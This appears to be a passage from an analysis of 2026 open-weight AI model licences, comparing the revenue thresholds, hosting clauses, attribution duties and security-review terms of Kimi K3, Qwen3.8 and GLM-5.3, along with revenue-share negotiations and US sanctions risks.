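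The writing app is the kind of finished product that Moonshot does not count as hosting, because subscribers supply the drafts but reach the model only through the correction feature. If the developer also charged other programmers for each request they sent to K3, the developer would be running a hosting business, but $60,000 in revenue would be far below the limit.

Whether the clause applies depends on what kind of company the user is, not on what it does with K3. Suppose a retail group with $500 million in revenue owns a small firm that sells access to Llama models. On a literal reading, the group needs an agreement with Moonshot before it can put K3 in its shopping assistant, even though nobody in the group hosts K3 for others. A retailer without such a subsidiary does not need one. Cursor is in a similar position to the group. Its editor is not a hosting business, but SpaceX, which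 bought it in August, sells access to the Grok models.

Moonshot's reference to "any" consecutive 12 months could include years long past, so a host whose revenue was $25 million in its best year and has since fallen to $8 million may still need an agreement. The licence also leaves "affiliates" undefined, so a start-up cannot tell whether to count the revenue of an investor that owns 30% of its shares. Stability AI avoided this question by counting only companies under the same majority control.

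Moonshot exempts internal use, which it defines as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its abilities available to anyone outside the company. A large cloud company can therefore use K3 to summarise its own meeting notes for free. If its engineers use K3 to write code that customers then receive, the exemption no longer applies.

It also exempts anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified hosting partner. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 had left open whether a business that buys access from an authorised host is covered by the host's permission. Under the K3 terms it is, and it does not have to credit the model. Other businesses must display "Kimi K3" once their product passes the user or revenue limits that already applied to Kimi K2.5. Certified hosts can therefore offer large customers an exemption from this requirement, which a company in Cursor's position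 might pay for.

### Alibaba's two licences

Alibaba previously offered its strongest Qwen models, the Max series, only through its own cloud. In August 2026 it released the weights of a Max model for the first time, under a custom licence. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reported that businesses that sell access to the model, or that offer an "AI work assistant", need a separate licence if their aggregate revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is free. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* adds that very large products must credit the model, with the same user and monthly revenue thresholds as in Moonshot's licence.

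Reports differ on what counts towards the $50 million. DeepLearning.AI describes hosting services or coding assistants "with revenue over $50 million annually", which could mean the revenue of the service alone. If so, a huge cloud company could sell access to Qwen3.8-Max until the service itself passed that threshold. eWeek and the news site Forkast both refer to the aggregate revenue of the business, so the limit would apply to the cloud company from the first day it sold access. This second meaning is more likely, since Moonshot's licence uses nearly the same words.

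Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 in the same month, so Forkast overstates the change when it describes the new licence as Alibaba abandoning Apache 2.0. Alibaba had not released any earlier Max model under any licence, so businesses gained the option of running one on their own machines. Forkast also reports that Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong, but this is weak evidence that investors liked the licence, because the company had just shown a strong new model.

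Alibaba has also kept some features for its own cloud. The downloadable model accepts only text and always reasons before it answers. The Qwen team says on the model's page that the hosted version adds image input, built-in tools and a default context window of a million tokens. A hosting company that pays for a licence would therefore still sell a more limited product than Alibaba's.

Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early preview of its next generation of models, are stricter in one respect. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI hardware, lists the model under the Qwen Community License 1.0. According to the licence text a user posted on Qwen's Hugging Face page, hosts and providers of work assistants must get a separate licence before any commercial use, whatever their revenue. This includes a student who charges friends $5 a month for access.

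The smaller model's stricter terms are odd, since Meta's terms tighten as its models get stronger. SemiAnalysis counts 176 billion weights in Flash-Next's main model and an attached lookup table, compared with 2.4 trillion in the Max model. Alibaba has given no reason for the stricter terms, but the difference in size may explain them. Few small companies could afford to run the Max model, so Alibaba would lose little by exempting them, whereas many could run Flash-Next and undercut Alibaba's price.

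The licence defines an AI work assistant as an independent product "primarily designed for AI-assisted coding or office productivity", and gives two of Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples. The definition excludes single-purpose tools such as a translator, assistants for other fields such as shopping, and assistants that are only one feature of a product with a different main purpose. Alibaba is protecting its own assistants from rivals built on its model. Moonshot's licence has no equivalent clause, and its definition of hosting expressly excludes products that embed a model in a "harness", the software that lets a model use tools. The maker of a coding assistant built on Kimi K3 would at most have to credit Moonshot, unless another company in its group sold model access.

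The writing app is a borderline case. If it only corrects and rephrases drafts, it resembles the translator and needs no licence. If its developer adds features that answer subscribers' emails and summarise their documents, it begins to look like an office assistant. With Qwen3.8-Max, this distinction would not matter below $50 million in revenue. With Flash-Next, the two features could oblige the developer of an app that earns $5,000 a month to negotiate with Alibaba.

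### GLM-5.3 and the $10 billion limit

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its GLM models under the MIT licence up to GLM-5.2, but published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August under a custom licence. An added clause, quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), requires hosting companies whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months to "pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. The clause requires Z.ai to decide the scope and method of the review "reasonably", but gives no criteria.

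noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian IT firm, reads the licence the same way and finds no other addition to the MIT terms. noze concludes that for an ordinary European company the licence works like MIT, and recommends recording the clause in a compliance file. Brand and Lambert are more worried about the word "affiliates". The English text does not define it, while the Chinese text uses a term that has a definition in Chinese law, so the two versions may count different companies. With a limit of $10 billion, this would matter mainly to a small host partly owned by a very large company.

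Z.ai may require a security review instead of a payment because of what the model can do. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the weights because of cybersecurity risk, and noze reports that the model more than tripled GLM-5.2's results at exploiting software flaws. A hosting company can watch for customers who misuse a model, which nobody can do when people run the weights at home. But the clause covers only the largest hosts, which already have the most staff to do this. A criminal could buy access from a smaller host with $50 million in revenue or download the weights. Whatever Z.ai intended, the review gives it a way to refuse or delay the largest cloud companies, and it could also use the review to discuss a commercial deal.

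### Which revenue counts

Licences that set a limit of $20 million differ in whose revenue they count and over what period. Moonshot uses the figure twice in one licence. The hosting clause applies it to a whole group's revenue over a year, and the duty to credit K3 applies it to one product's revenue over a month. Since $20 million a month is $240 million a year, the duty to credit the model starts at twelve times the annual revenue set for the hosting clause. Mistral AI applies the same figure to a company's revenue in the preceding month for Devstral 2, and MiniMax applies it to the yearly revenue of products that use M3.

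Whether a licence counts group revenue or only revenue from the model matters most for a company that earns a small share of its revenue from models. Suppose a cloud company with $80 billion in revenue sells $100,000 worth of access to a new model in its first month. If the developer counts group revenue, the company needs an agreement before the first sale. If the developer counts only revenue from the model, the company could sell access for years without an agreement. A limit on group revenue is also easier to check, because large companies publish their total revenue but seldom publish what they earn from a single model. Lambert has not seen the largest cloud companies break down usage by type of model.

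Here is how the four licences treat four companies that want to use the model in their business. "Free" means the company only has to keep the notices.

| Company and yearly group revenue | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing app, $60,000 | Free | Free | Probably free, as a single-purpose tool | Free |
| Warehouse software firm that sells no model access, $30 million | Free | Free | Free | Free |
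| Hosting company, $19 million | Free until revenue passes $20 million | Free until revenue passes $50 million | Needs a licence | Free |
| Large cloud company, over $10 billion | Needs an agreement | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs to pass a review |

The warehouse firm owes nothing because all three developers' licences consider the type of business before its revenue. Its product earns about $2.5 million a month, so it does not have to credit Moonshot or Alibaba either. Stability AI's licence does not consider the type of business, so the same firm would need a paid agreement once its revenue reached $1 million. Under Alibaba's Max licence, a warehouse firm, airline or bank that sells neither model access nor a work assistant would owe Alibaba at most a credit, however large it grew. eWeek's interpretation that the licence ensures any successful business "eventually pays a toll"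 is therefore too broad.

The $19 million host has a different problem, because its obligations change suddenly when it passes the limit. If its revenue grew to $20.1 million, with $5 million from K3, and Moonshot asked for 30% of the K3 revenue, the host would owe $1.5 million a year, which is more than the $1.1 million its revenue had grown by. It might do better to turn customers away. A share that applied only to K3 sales above some amount would avoid this. Moonshot could agree to one in a negotiation, but the public licence does not require it to.

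### Moonshot's share of the revenue

In August Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting K3 on their clouds. According to Outlook Business, an Indian magazine that summarised the report, Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services, terms similar to those it had offered other large customers. A deal would be the first major arrangement of this kind between a Chinese AI company and a large American cloud provider.

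The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled how to divide the revenue, who would have access to data, or how to audit token usage. Auditing is an issue because the measure changed. Moonshot can learn from public accounts whether Amazon is above $20 million, but only Amazon knows how many K3 tokens it sells. Access to data is sensitive because, as Interconnected notes, some customers do not want their documents on systems that a Chinese company controls. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, also drawing on Reuters, warned in late August that the talks could fail. None of the three cloud companies appears to have announced a deal by early December.

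Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT firm, said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot but did not give the terms. Moonshot has reportedly made similar deals with other small cloud platforms. Forkast reported that Alibaba was also negotiating revenue shares for its own model but had not settled on a rate.

In July, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, according to Fortune (2026). If a host sold at that price, Moonshot's 30% share could be up to $4.50, slightly more than the $4.40 that Z.ai then charged in total for GLM-5.2. K3 would still be much cheaper than Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable, at $50. In May, Moonshot's annualised revenue was more than $200 million, according to its financial adviser. Hosts would have to sell about $670 million of K3 access a year for a 30% share to match that.

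Users argued about the limit on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. One called K3 "a licensable model" and denied that it was open weight. Another thought it natural for Moonshot to protect an expensive model from "mega corps" when personal use was free. A third replied that this defence would suit a model that small companies could run, but that K3 needs about $1 million of hardware, which no company with less than $20 million in revenue could afford. This user concluded that in practice no company could use K3 without permission, and that prices were therefore about the same everywhere.

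The user's conclusion goes too far. Companies may use K3 internally or in most products without permission, and a host with $19 million in revenue could find $1 million for hardware, although it would need more machines to serve many customers. But the user is largely right about hosts. Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Another user noted that the limit applies to revenue, not profit. Hosts spend most of their revenue on chips and electricity, so a company can pass $20 million while making very little profit.

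Willison found seven companies selling K3 through OpenRouter on release day, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. The matching prices fit the complaint about competition, because a host that gives up 30% of its revenue has less room to cut prices. But hosts often copy the developer's price at first, and K3 needs so much hardware that there is little room for discounts anyway. Prices several months later would be better evidence of the licence's effect.

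### Developers that charge hosts nothing

DeepSeek has not followed Moonshot. Forkast describes DeepSeek's licence as custom, royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable. That description looks out of date, because it fits V3's original licence, which DeepSeek replaced with the MIT licence when it released R1, according to Brand and Lambert. Neither the original licence nor the MIT licence makes hosts pay. DeepSeek instead competes on price. In July its V4 model cost $0.87 per million output tokens, about a seventeenth of K3's price. A rival host could legally sell V4 without DeepSeek's permission, but would struggle to charge less than DeepSeek and still cover its electricity costs.

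Z.ai kept the MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 321 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. It first offered the model for free under the name "Ox Alpha" without saying who had made it, and the model became popular among programmers on OpenRouter. Other companies could sell the model as soon as Z.ai confirmed its identity and released the weights. Just after the confirmation, the hosting company Featherless announced that it was offering the model. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026) lists a 50% discount from Z.ai until 9 September. Under the MIT licence, Z.ai could not charge Featherless or refuse it permission, so it could compete mainly on price and quality.

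GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348 downloads by 2 September and GLM-5.3 had 94,403, according to noze. The smaller Flash model fits on much cheaper hardware and had just had weeks of free publicity, which explains the gap better than its MIT licence does. GLM-5.3's licence restricts only hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue, and few of its possible users are anywhere near that size.

The Flash release shows how quickly a developer under the MIT licence can face competition from other hosts. It cannot show how much money Z.ai lost, because customers who bought from Featherless might never have bought from Z.ai, and a price war during a launch discount is a poor guide to the following year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who can change hosts with one line of code. Businesses that buy models through Amazon or Microsoft change less easily, and a developer with a licence like Moonshot's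 may care more about those businesses.

A strict licence can also drive users to another model. Willison argued in April 2025 that Llama's licence, though only slightly limiting, could be the deciding factor against using it once good alternatives existed. Brand and Lambert make a similar point about the models licensed in 2026, which compete with many open and closed models. They also describe a reversal between countries, in which Google and Meta had moved to Apache 2.0 while the strongest Chinese developers became more restrictive. A month after they wrote, Meta adopted a hosting limit for Muse Spark Open with the same $20 million figure as Moonshot's, so American developers are not all moving towards permissive licences.

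### A Chinese supplier in the contract

An American host that downloads a model under the MIT licence has no dealings with the developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the US government ban this, because downloading a public file could count as an exempt transfer of information. By contrast, the host of a Kimi K3 service above the revenue limit has to sign a contract with a company in Beijing and probably pay it.

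The newsletter Interconnected explains that paid contracts between hosts and Moonshot make restrictions easier to apply. The US Commerce Department has a little-used power, the ICTS rule, to block technology transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries. A host with such a contract can hardly argue that no transaction exists. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, the contract itself would be prohibited.

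Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist. American officials have accused the company of using Anthropic's technology to help build K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies both accusations and told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its design. A 70% share of revenue is worth less to a cloud company if it might have to cancel the agreement within months and move every K3 customer to another model. This may be one reason talks with the largest American providers were slow.

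A general ban looked less likely by September, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a non-binding report recommending a more limited measure, which would bar Chinese models from federal contract work (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

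A rule on federal contracts would restrict which models contractors use, whereas sanctions would restrict payments. The rule would apply whatever the model's licence, so a contractor running GLM-5.3-Flash on its own machines under the MIT licence would be affected as much as one that bought K3 from a certified host. If the warehouse software firm supplied army depots, it could have to remove K3 even if it owed Moonshot nothing. It could not safely switch to Muse Spark Open, because Meta forbids military use. It could still use OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma 4, because Apache 2.0 does not restrict who the firm's customers are or what they use the software for.
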